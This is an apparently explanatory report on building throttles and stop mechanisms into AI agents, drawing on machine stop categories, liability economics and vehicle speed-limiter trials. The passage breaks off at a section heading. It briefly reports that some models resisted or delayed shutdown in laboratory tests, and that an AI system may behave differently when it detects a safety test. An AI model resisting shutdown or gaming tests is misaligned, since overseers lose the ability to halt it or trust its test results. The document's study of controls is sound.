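# Speed limits and stop mechanisms built into AI systems: how they could be required, rewarded and enforced

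## How speed limits and stops work in machines and in AI systems

A built-in safeguard is a limit or stop that is part of a product and works without the user choosing to obey a rule. Examples include the emergency button on a factory machine and the device that keeps a lorry below a set speed. AI systems can have both limits and stops. A speed limit, or throttle, caps how fast a system produces output, takes actions or uses computing power. A stop mechanism is any means of halting all or part of a running system.

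Providers of AI services already limit how fast customers can use them, mostly for commercial reasons. Safety became a pressing concern with AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. An agent that invents a file path may delete the wrong file, whereas a chatbot making the same error would misinform its reader. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, cites the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026.

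### A rule for the user or a part of the product

The effect of a speed limit sign depends on whether the driver sees it, accepts it and expects a fine for ignoring it. A speed limiter acts directly on the vehicle, so it works whatever the driver thinks of the limit, unless he disconnects it. The difficulty of doing so is called tamper resistance. An AI service usually has both kinds of control. Its terms of use work like a sign, since they forbid fraud but rely on customers to comply. Its servers work like a limiter when they automatically reject a customer's requests beyond 50 per minute.

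A standing instruction that a developer gives the model, for instance to let people switch it off, is harder to classify. It ships with the product but works only as far as the model follows it. In laboratory tests, some models have prevented or delayed their own shutdown despite such instructions, a behaviour that researchers call shutdown resistance. Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get round. On that view, an instruction to the model is a rule to be obeyed, like a road sign, rather than a built-in stop.

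Tao (2025) argues in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* that shut-off switches belong inside the AI system, while society has to set up limits on the system's access to resources. This distinction is less clear in practice, because a provider that enforces a resource limit on its own servers has built that limit into the product.

### The parts of an AI service

A large language model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and the output comes in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. The output does nothing by itself. In Perez's example, when a user wants an email sent, the model outputs a request, and a program with access to the email account has to send the email.

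Reid and colleagues divide the software around the model into a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, so that the system repeatedly plans, acts and observes. The scaffold gives the model its tools, such as a memory or a company database. To use most tools, the software needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account. The software runs on servers, often a cloud company's, which in turn need specialised chips and a power supply. The developer, the firm that makes the model, and the deployer, the firm or public body that puts it to use, each control part of this chain. The model and the software around it ordinarily run on different firms' servers.

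Perez identifies six places at which someone can halt a running agent. Each could in principle carry a speed limit too.

| Place | What a speed limit could cap | What a stop achieves | What escapes the stop | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Length of each output | No further output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools | Calls, changes or payments per minute | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry or use another route | Deployer |
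| The program's server | Running time, number of agents | The program ends | Someone can start it again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
| The model's servers | Requests and tokens per minute | The model answers no more requests | The program, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The chips | Computing capacity | No access to processors | Copies of the model on other chips | Chip maker or regulator |
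| The power supply | Electricity drawn | The equipment goes dark | Effects outside the building; logs may suffer damage | Utility or data centre |

None of the controls in the table undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. Messages stay sent and orders stay placed, which Perez calls the blind spot of a stop. No one listed in the last column holds all the controls, so halting a whole agent can require action by several firms.

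The table also assumes that the model's provider runs the model. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, the user can be the developer's customer, the deployer and the server operator at once. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training*, a survey of controls that act during inference, that a model on a consumer's own machine has no shared monitoring, which leaves only controls on the chips.

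### What a speed limit can count

Limits on output are the most developed. Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud division as it stood on 22 May 2026 and found that all four publish such limits. Anthropic's first customer tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. Its fourth allowed 4,000 requests, eighty times as many, and up to 10 million tokens. OpenAI's tiers depend on how much the customer has paid, with thresholds between $5 and $1,000. These limits are based on the customer's account, not the danger of the task, and they show little more than that throttling works at scale.

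For agents, the number of actions matters more than the amount of text. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage computer clusters, in which each agent and each session has a budget for tool calls, changes per time window, tokens and spending. A rate limit alone doesn't cap the total, because an agent limited to ten changes a minute can make any number of changes if it runs long enough. An agent with a total budget of fifty changes has to halt or ask for more after the fiftieth.

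The effect of a rate limit also depends on what it applies to. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, applies the limit to each credential and network address, so that a thief with a stolen key cannot rapidly copy a database. It also lets operators set lower limits for resource-intensive operations. A request over the limit must have no side effects, because rejecting a request after part of it has been carried out would create a new fault.

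Operators can also set quotas on computing power, measured as processor capacity or running time. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), throttling or ending agents that exceed their quotas keeps a service available for others but lowers the quality of the output, and the thresholds need careful tuning.

None of these limits slows the development of new models. A firm can throttle every agent it runs while training the successor at full speed, or suspend training while leaving its existing agents unthrottled. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for a capacity to pace automated AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints. Perez notes that these proposals address how fast capability grows, but not how to stop a system already in operation. Similarly, the legal compute thresholds that Ansari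 reviewed all apply to training, and none imposes a duty on inference.

### From one account to the whole model

A stop can be partial. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommended that developers be able to quickly restrict a released model for some or all of its users or functions. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a range of such measures: restricting particular users, limiting how often they can use the model, removing a feature, banning a kind of use, and shutting the model down. Ansari found that Anthropic's published policy escalates from throttling a customer to suspending and then terminating access.

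A stop is a speed limit of zero, so limits and stops lie on one scale. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) uses both in its proposal for markets in which many agents trade. Automatic circuit breakers, a term borrowed from stock exchanges, would first slow particular fast-moving agents or raise their transaction costs. In the worst case, they would pause all non-essential agent activity until someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The breaker in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* has simple triggers. It opens, and a human takes over, when an agent has repeatedly failed to repair the same object, when the rules have repeatedly blocked its requests, or when a change has not improved the reading that prompted it.

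How much of a product a stop has to shut down depends on how finely the product can separate its users and functions. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

An interlock acts earlier than a limit or a stop, by preventing operation until a safety condition is met. A microwave oven, for example, stays off while its door is open. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies this idea to AI agents working on live systems. The agents can read freely, but a person must approve any change, and a gateway refuses all deletions. Each approval expires and covers one exact command, so nobody can reuse it for a different one.

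### What state the halt leaves behind

Stopping a machine can cause harm. A chemical plant controls its heat, pressure and reacting material only while it runs properly, and suddenly cutting the power may release them. Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm, and they classify stops by how they reach that state.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* calls an uncontrolled stop, cuts power immediately and lets the machine come to rest on its own. In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power until it has come to a controlled halt. A category 2 stop is a controlled halt with the power left on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains that a robot arm making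 a category 2 stop stays on its planned path and its drives remain powered. Categories 0 and 1 may be used for emergency shutdown but category 2 may not, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, which is a manufacturer's glossary entry and not the text of the standard.

The categories are only an analogy for agents, but a useful one. Revoking all of an agent's credentials at once resembles category 0: it is quick, but it may leave a payment made without the matching booking. A category 1 stop would refuse new tasks, finish or cancel pending steps, save the logs, and only then revoke the credentials. Pausing an agent while its credentials stay valid looks like category 2, and the machine builders' reservation seems to apply too, since anything that restarts the program also restores its full powers.

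Which of these counts as safe depends on the task. The AI Act requires that a high-risk system can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez finds that the Act doesn't define that state or explain how a system reaches it.

### How far a system travels before it halts

A car's stopping distance shows why limits and stops belong together. It has two parts, the road covered while the driver reacts and the road covered while the brakes work:

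distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers about 14 metres before braking starts and another 14 while braking, for a total of 28 metres. At 100 km/h it covers about 28 metres before braking and 55 while braking. The total is 83 metres, about three times the stopping distance at half the speed.

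Perez illustrates the general point with trains. Physics determines how long a train takes to stop at a given speed with given brakes, and no rule can change that. But rules on speed, spacing or brakes can make sure a train can stop in time to avoid a hazard.

For agents a similar sum counts actions in place of metres:

actions before the halt = agents × actions per minute × minutes to detect, decide and carry out

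In a hypothetical example, 100 agents each take 10 actions a minute and are halted 30 minutes after the first harmful action. They complete 30,000 actions in that time. Halving either the rate or the delay reduces the total to 15,000, and halving both reduces it to 7,500.

Suppose further that, of the 30 minutes, people need 20 to notice the problem, 8 to decide and 2 to carry out the halt. An instantaneous switch would then prevent only 2,000 of the 30,000 actions, so a faster switch helps little when the operator notices late. A throttle works from the first minute, before anyone has noticed the problem, but it can't end the episode. At half speed, with no stop, the same agents reach 30,000 actions after an hour. A budget of 50 actions per agent would hold the total to 5,000 however long people took, provided that no person or agent could start new agents with fresh budgets.

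The calculation treats all actions alike, though one deletion may do more harm than a thousand look-ups. That is a reason to give dangerous operations their own, lower limits. The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the halt reaches every agent and that no instructions remain in a queue.

### Ways to require a safeguard, and two ways to write the rule

A legislature can require speed limits and stop mechanisms in products and leave the details to a technical standard. Courts can make firms pay for harm that these safeguards would have prevented, which gives firms and their insurers a reason to want them fitted. Large buyers, including public bodies, can refuse products that lack them.

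A requirement can be written as a design standard, which prescribes a particular feature, or as a performance standard, which prescribes a result and leaves the means open. The US Congress set a design standard in 1893 when it required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes, while an emission limit for engines is a performance standard. For the agents above, a design standard might require a throttle of five actions a minute, and a performance standard might allow no more than 1,000 actions after the first sign of trouble. An inspector can check the throttle quickly, but the rule will still require it after engineers have found something better, and a firm can comply while running more and more agents. The performance standard covers all three factors in the calculation at once and lets the firm choose which to adjust, but it needs a test that both the firm and the inspector trust,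 and a definition of the first sign of trouble.

More ambitious proposals face the same difficulty. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests legal limits on the measured "agency level" of AI systems, similar to emission standards, but these would require an accepted way to measure agency. The AI Act's clause on stopping mixes the two forms by specifying both a mechanism (a button or "a similar procedure") and a result (a halt in a safe state). Without a definition of a safe state, a manufacturer can more easily show that the button exists than that pressing it brings the system to a halt in such a state.

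## When theory favours requiring a safeguard over punishing the harm

Before a legislature drafts a requirement, it has to decide whether it needs one. It could instead let firms choose their own safeguards and make them pay for any harm their products cause. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two approaches in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). He concluded that neither is necessarily better and that using both together generally serves society best.

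### What decides between liability and regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether it can escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Firms often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. A firm that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows about its product, whereas a regulator who can't tell how firms' risks differ has to set one standard for all of them. In the working paper behind the 1984 article, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell illustrates this by asking how much an authority could know about the danger that one tree in his backyard poses to his neighbour's garage. The regulator may know more when assessing a risk takes medical or ecological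 expertise. With AI, each side probably knows something the other doesn't. A deployer knows what its agents can access, while an authority that collects incident reports from many firms may recognise a danger that each firm has seen only once.

The next two factors favour regulation. An injurer whose assets can't cover the harm it causes, which economists call judgment-proof, has too little reason to be careful. An injurer may also escape suit because the harm is hard to trace, appears years later, or is too small for any one victim to justify going to court. Harm caused by an AI agent that works through several firms' servers could be hard to trace.

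Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while inspectors have to check safe and unsafe firms alike. But each lawsuit is expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

The model puts the first three factors into symbols. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

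x + p(x)·h

Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. A firm under liability minimises something else:

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

The new terms are q, the probability that victims sue, and y, the firm's assets. If sued, the firm pays for the harm or hands over everything it owns, whichever is less. Its expected liability equals the expected harm only if victims are certain to sue and its assets cover the harm. Otherwise the firm spends too little on care.

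### A safeguard that pays for society but not for the firm

Suppose an AI service has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm in a given year, which makes the expected harm $10 million. A stop mechanism costing $3 million a year would halve that chance. It would reduce the expected harm by $5 million a year, $2 million more than it costs.

A firm that had $10 billion to lose and was certain to be sued would buy the mechanism. A firm that can lose only $1 billion expects to pay $1 million a year. The mechanism would save it $0.5 million, less than the mechanism costs, so the firm would not buy it and the victims would carry most of the risk.

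A firm breaks even on the safeguard if it has $6 billion of assets. But if victims sue only half the time, the safeguard saves even a firm with $10 billion just $2.5 million, so the firm declines to adopt it. Shavell would correct for the missed lawsuits by raising damages in proportion, here to $20 billion, but a firm with $10 billion can't pay that.

A negligence rule, under which only careless injurers pay, would help somewhat. If courts treated omitting the mechanism as negligence, fitting it would remove all of the firm's liability instead of half, and the break-even point would fall to $3 billion. The firm with $1 billion would still not fit it. Courts also mostly judge how carefully someone acts, not how often, so Shavell expects careful injurers to do too much of a risky activity under a negligence rule. This matters for speed limits because a firm could fit a stop to every agent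 and then run ten times as many without paying for the added risk.

Another remedy is compulsory insurance, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers for the most capable AI models. In the example, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $10 million without the mechanism and $5 million with it, so the firm would spend $3 million on the mechanism to save $5 million in premiums. The law has to require the insurance, because a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay. The insurer must also be able to tell whether the mechanism works.

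The example so far has assumed that the firm has no competitors. If it has rivals, leaving out a safeguard may also win it a lead worth far more than $3 million. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when their private risk could reach 90%, though a stylised game is weak evidence of how company boards behave. A rule that binds every competitor would remove the lead a firm gains by skipping the safeguard, whereas liability offsets that gain only if the firm expects to pay enough.

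### One standard for unequal risks

A mandate has its own weakness, which Shavell illustrates with numbers. Each party in his example could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and only the party itself knows how much. The best uniform standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. Parties that could cause less than $55,000 of harm then spend more than their risk justifies, and those above that figure spend too little. Whether this beats liability depends on how much the parties own and how often victims sue:

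| Assets of each party | Probability of suit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard when combined with liability | Parties that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with potential harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with potential harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the first two rows, combining the standard with liability is best. The standard can be low because the threat of liability leads the more dangerous parties to exceed it. In the last row, that threat is too weak to add anything.

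Shavell's model assumes that every party has the same assets, but AI firms differ widely in how much they can lose, and two of them usually share responsibility for a product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can backfire, while suitable standards for both firms raise safety and performance above what the market would produce. The effect of putting liability on the developer is less predictable. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), liability gives the developer a reason to want safer customers, but it also reduces the profit that both firms use to pay for safety, and the developer may pass the cost on through higher access fees.

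A mandate can also cover too many systems. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that punishing all risk-taking lowers welfare where the risk is small and faster innovation benefits everyone. To punish only harmful risk-taking, the regulator would need to know the risk and speed of each line of development in advance.

### The Principle of Required Prohibition

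Shavell's argument is about costs. Two philosophers, Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Need for speed?*, reach a mandate from a moral principle. They want the law to require a device that makes it impossible to exceed the speed limit in almost every vehicle. Their Principle of Required Prohibition says that the state ought to regulate the design of a product if four conditions hold:

1. Regulating the design can significantly reduce the harm that users do to others through illegal use, without causing comparable harm when people obey the law.
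2. That use ought to be illegal.
3. The regulation leaves every significant lawful use possible.
4. There is no other feasible and more efficient way to avoid the harm.

They argue that cars meet the first condition because speeding kills thousands of people and trials suggest that limiters would prevent many of those deaths. AI systems have no comparable casualty record. An agent can delete the wrong files or help a thief copy a database, but the largest feared harms have not happened, so nobody can estimate what share of them a throttle would prevent. A badly designed stop may also cause harm by leaving a task half finished.

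The second condition is easy to meet for cars because the legal limit existed before the limiter. Fraud and computer break-ins are already illegal, but there is no generally accepted limit on how many actions an AI agent may take per minute. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen point out that a fixed cap of 130 km/h would not stop anyone from speeding in a town, so they prefer a limiter that reads road signs or uses satellite positioning. An AI throttle would likewise have to distinguish dangerous operations from harmless ones.

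A speed limiter prevents no lawful driving except in exceptional cases. The third condition depends heavily on such precision, which the two philosophers illustrate by imagining an assault rifle that fails to fire only when the target is illegal. If it existed, they argue, the state should ban ordinary assault rifles. A general AI throttle is much less precise, because it slows a fraudster and a company indexing its own archive equally. The eighty-fold gap between Anthropic's lowest and highest request limits suggests that lawful demand varies widely. A stop mechanism has little effect on lawful users as long as nobody triggers it by mistake.

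The fourth condition is that no better method exists. The authors admit that nobody can be certain of this, so they argue from the limited success of cameras, warning signs and driver education. The alternatives for AI, such as vetting customers or securing the systems that agents might attack, have a much shorter track record.

A stop mechanism therefore comes closer to satisfying the principle than a general speed limit does. But the principle covers only harm from illegal use. It does not apply when an agent wipes a database while its owner is acting legally, so the case for a safeguard there has to rest on reasoning like Shavell's.

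### Emergencies and the user's freedom

Breaking a speed limit is sometimes the safer choice, for instance when a driver has misjudged an overtaking manoeuvre, and a limiter could prevent it. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that creating a new risk isn't enough reason to reject a safeguard that removes a much larger one. Ferries rightly have to carry safety vests, even though a vest could strangle someone who puts it on wrongly. They add that drivers with limiters overtook less in simulator experiments, and they exempt police cars, ambulances and fire engines.

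Exempting emergency users from speed limits, as road rules do for ambulances, would only partly work for AI. An exemption would help a security team that needs its agents at full speed to contain an attack. But an ambulance is easy to recognise, whereas an attacker can pose as a defender when opening an account, so the provider would have to verify security teams before an emergency.

Another objection comes from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, who worries that technology that removes the option of doing wrong also erodes people's moral agency. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen answer that drivers with a speed limiter still have plenty of moral choices, such as whether to tailgate or pay attention. They also think saving thousands of lives would justify a small loss of agency. Brownsword's argument would also favour cars that could break through the barriers around pedestrian streets, since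 their drivers would have one more opportunity to choose not to do wrong.

How much a limit on an AI system intrudes on its user depends on what it restricts. A user who delegates a task to an agent has already given up choosing each step, so a cap on the agent's deletions per minute takes little freedom from him. A limit on what someone may read or write with an AI system's help would intrude more, and the comparison with speeding doesn't settle whether it is justified.

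### When safety leads people to take more risk

Users may respond to a safeguard by taking more risk. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the mid to late 1960s the US government required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other features. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded that total deaths had not fallen, because additional deaths outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. He argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers took more risks because the rules had made accidents less harmful to them.

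Later studies mostly found a smaller offsetting effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited research finding that seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used a richer data set and found little or no offsetting.

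*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that Formula One drivers, by contrast, became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that the safety changes of 1963–1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "primitive" but stood by the theory, and said the debate is about the size of the response.

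Most of the features that Peltzman studied make crashes more survivable but leave the driver free to go faster. A speed limiter prevents the driver from speeding up, though the driver can still follow too closely. By this reasoning, riskier behaviour is more likely to offset the benefit of a stop mechanism for AI than that of a throttle. An operator who trusts the stop mechanism may give an agent wider access or watch it less. If the firm in the earlier example responded to the halved risk by running twice as many agents, the expected harm would return to $10 million, although society would also get the extra agents' work. Developers competing for a lead may, like racing drivers, be more inclined than commuters to trade added safety for speed.

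*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, takes this reasoning further, arguing that a safety measure could make an AI system's first failure worse by delaying it until the system is more powerful. In the same way, chalk helps a climber hold on, but if she is going to fall anyway, it only lets her fall from higher up. The argument depends on the assumptions that failure will come eventually and that its harm grows with the system's power. A stop that kept working as systems improved would undermine the first assumption, and a cap on the system's power would limit the harm.

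### What the wording does to later inventions

A mandate also affects which safeguards engineers develop next. Suppose the law requires the $3 million stop mechanism from the example, and someone then thinks of a $1 million device that would cut the risk by 80% instead of half. Under this design standard, firms would still have to buy the old mechanism, so the new device would only add to their costs. A firm that can't pay for the harm has little reason to fund the new device's development.

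A performance standard that requires firms to halve the risk would let them switch and save $2 million a year. Society would gain another $3 million, because the expected harm would fall from $5 million to $2 million. But the standard gives firms no reward for going beyond the required result, while liability does if they have enough to lose.

A performance standard needs a test, which is hard to devise when the disaster is rare. The mechanism is supposed to reduce the yearly chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than 0.05%, a regulator would need about 6,000 years of operation without a disaster across all comparable systems. The regulator therefore has to use a substitute, such as the number of actions that agents complete after someone presses the stop button in a drill. The result is useful only if systems that halt quickly in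 drills also do so in real emergencies, and an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. If the test does not predict performance in real emergencies, a firm can meet the standard and still be dangerous.

### A mandate, an incentive or both

Theory favours requiring a safeguard when the possible harm far exceeds what firms own, or when victims could not trace the harm to its source. In either case, a regulator must also be able to define the safeguard and check it at reasonable cost. Stop mechanisms for AI systems that could do billions of dollars of damage meet these conditions fairly well.

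Incentives alone make more sense where the firm can pay for the harm it causes, victims know whom to sue, and the right setting varies from task to task. A retailer whose agent issues refunds knows how many it normally issues in an hour and bears most of the loss from a mistake, so it can choose its own speed limit. Subsidies are a less reliable incentive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often be harmful.

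In Shavell's model, the best policy between these cases combines a modest required minimum with liability for harm, even for firms that meet the minimum. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer would sometimes let compliance replace liability or reduce the penalties, because fear of lawsuits can deter innovation that benefits society more than the innovator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar exchange, in which developers that join a private oversight scheme gain protection from certain suits over users' misuse. Which approach is better depends on how good the standard is. If it is only a modest minimum, immunity removes the reason for dangerous firms to do more.

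For speed limits, the law could combine the two approaches by requiring every agent to have a working throttle but letting the firm choose the setting and making it pay for harm if it set the throttle too high. An inspector could then check that the throttle works without knowing the safe speed for every task. A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm would still set its throttle too high unless the law also required insurance or minimum assets.

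## What happened when vehicles were fitted with speed limiters

Speed limiters come in two main kinds. The older kind, which Americans call a governor, keeps a lorry or bus below the same maximum speed on every road. IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026) gives 65 mph as a typical setting. The newer kind, intelligent speed assistance, determines the speed limit on the current road and responds when the driver exceeds it.

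Speed limiters respond to speeding in very different ways. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol*, a test procedure from an insurer-funded American institute, separates advisory systems, which warn the driver, from active ones, which make the accelerator harder to press or limit the engine's power. Some active systems let the driver override them freely, while others allow little or no override.

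### What EU law requires of new cars

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made intelligent speed assistance compulsory, from July 2022 for new models and from July 2024 for every new vehicle sold. The system gets the limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test on public roads, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. Manufacturers must maintain that reliability for 14 years and supply free map updates for the first seven.

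Manufacturers can choose what the car does when the driver exceeds the limit. It may flash a light and make a sound, flash a light and vibrate or stiffen the accelerator, only stiffen the accelerator, or reduce the engine's power. A car that only flashes and beeps therefore complies, and the sound may last no more than five seconds, to limit annoyance to the driver. Even if the car reduces power, the driver must be able to override it by pressing the pedal harder. The driver can also switch the whole system off until the car is next started.

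Press accounts have often described this as a compulsory limiter. *Speed limiters are now mandatory in the UK*, an article in the motoring magazine evo, said the system would limit engine power. But in Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently*, the motoring association AA called the system advisory and noted that it isn't mandatory in the UK. The AA's description fits the cars that beep, although the EU rules also allow a system that restrains the car. In its weakest legal form, the device warns the driver but does not limit the car's speed.

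The same EU law is stricter about the event data recorder, which records a car's speed and braking around the time of a collision but does not control the car. Drivers cannot deactivate it. For alcohol interlocks, which keep a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, the law requires only a standard interface that makes them easier to install later.

### A test that good and bad systems can both pass

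The 90% requirement is a performance standard, and tests in 2026 exposed a weakness in how it measures accuracy. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, drove three cars on real roads and measured how much of the distance they covered with the correct limit and how accurate they were where the limit changed. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that the worst car was right for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes. The best scored 98.4% and 90.3%. All three displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 or 100 mph.

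The gap arises because a long stretch of motorway with one correct reading can outweigh several mistakes in a town. Drivers notice the mistakes, and Thatcham argues that they lose trust in the system and turn it off. Its test of three cars did not measure how often drivers do this. Better evidence should exist, because the European Commission requires manufacturers to report how much people drive with the system off or overridden. From July 2024, national authorities had to pass on the combined figures at least every six months for two years.

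### Measured effects on speeding

The most detailed British trials tested a system that ignored the accelerator once the car reached the speed limit. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008) report in *Executive Summary of Project Results* that 79 drivers each used a converted Skoda for six months. The system was off in the first month, on for the next four and off again in the last. Drivers could override it with a button on the steering wheel or by pushing the pedal to the floor.

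In *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*, Lai and Carsten found that while the system was on, drivers covered less distance above the limit on all roads except those with a 20 mph limit. The system reduced very high speeds much more than average speeds, and speeds varied less. Most of the improvement disappeared in the final month, so the device had restrained drivers but had not given them a lasting habit.

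The drivers who most needed restraining (young drivers, men and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed) overrode the system more than others did. Overriding was most common on 70 mph roads. 62% of the participants supported requiring the device on all new vehicles, though people who volunteer for such a trial may be more sympathetic than the public. A lorry driver in a separate trial disliked and distrusted his system throughout, but it reduced his speeding too.

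New York City tested a stricter version on its own fleet. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 vehicles with an active system to 270 similar vehicles without one. The device stopped a vehicle from accelerating once it was 11 mph over the limit. Drivers couldn't turn it off, but in an emergency they could press a button to suspend it for 15 seconds.

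The researchers counted only the time when traffic was light enough for a driver to speed. In the equipped vehicles, the share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell from 3.17% to 1.14%. In the comparison group it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. Speeding by less than 11 mph didn't change. The device did nothing below that threshold, so this is strong evidence that the device caused the drop.

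The city also fitted the device to vehicles with a history of severe speeding. Among 130 of these, the share of time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49%, though the comparison covered only the 30 days before and the 30 days after. The vehicles spent slightly more time speeding by less than 11 mph. A fixed 11 mph allowance is generous on slow streets, since it lets a driver do 31 mph in a 20 mph zone. The report suggested allowing a percentage over the limit instead.

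London had similar results. The transport authority's own evaluation, which Yahoodik and colleagues cite, covered two bus routes with active systems. In 20 mph zones, the share of time spent speeding fell from 14.9% to 1.0% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on the other.

*Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), a later report for the insurers' institute, draws on the experience of 13 fleets and six other organisations. Fleets with active systems largely reported less speeding and sometimes lower costs. The report is useful evidence about adoption but weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the fleets chose to install the systems.

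### Estimated effects on crashes

None of these trials shows directly how many crashes the devices prevent. Serious crashes are rare, and a few hundred vehicles over a few months produce too few to compare. So researchers measure the change in speed and use other data to estimate the change in crashes.

Carsten's *The Science Behind Intelligent Speed Assistance* summarises the power model, a common way to estimate how changes in average speed affect crashes. In this model, injury crashes on a road change roughly with the square of the average speed, and fatal crashes with its fourth power. If the average speed falls by 5%, the model predicts about 10% fewer injury crashes (1 − 0.95²) and 19% fewer fatal ones (1 − 0.95⁴).

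Carsten's own estimates for Great Britain use related models of speed and crash risk. They show how much depends on the driver's power to override:

| Type of system | Estimated reduction in injury crashes of equipped vehicles |
|---|---|
| Advisory | 2.7% |
| Active, overridable | 12.0% |
| Active, not overridable | 28.9% |

Carsten estimates that a non-overridable system would reduce fatal crashes by about 50%. Carsten and Tate (2005) gave a lower estimate in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, where they predicted that fitting a simple non-overridable system to every vehicle would prevent 20% of injury crashes and 37% of fatal ones. Estimates for advisory systems vary even more. Wall (2011), in *Road Safety Benefits of Intelligent Speed Adaptation for Australia*, cites a possible reduction of up to 10%, several times Carsten's figure. The ranking of the three systems is therefore better established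 than the percentages.

Carsten also used a model to forecast that the technology would prevent 13% of Britain's fatal crashes between 2010 and 2070 if buyers and manufacturers adopted it at their own pace, and 30% if regulation required it. The rules the EU later adopted allow a weaker system than the one he recommended.

Some fleets report fewer crashes. The safety director of Western Express, an American haulage company, said in CCJ's *U.S. fleets test emerging safety technology* that average miles per accident rose by 56% in the first year. But the company introduced collision mitigation technology at around the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from limiting speed.

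### Lorries with a fixed maximum

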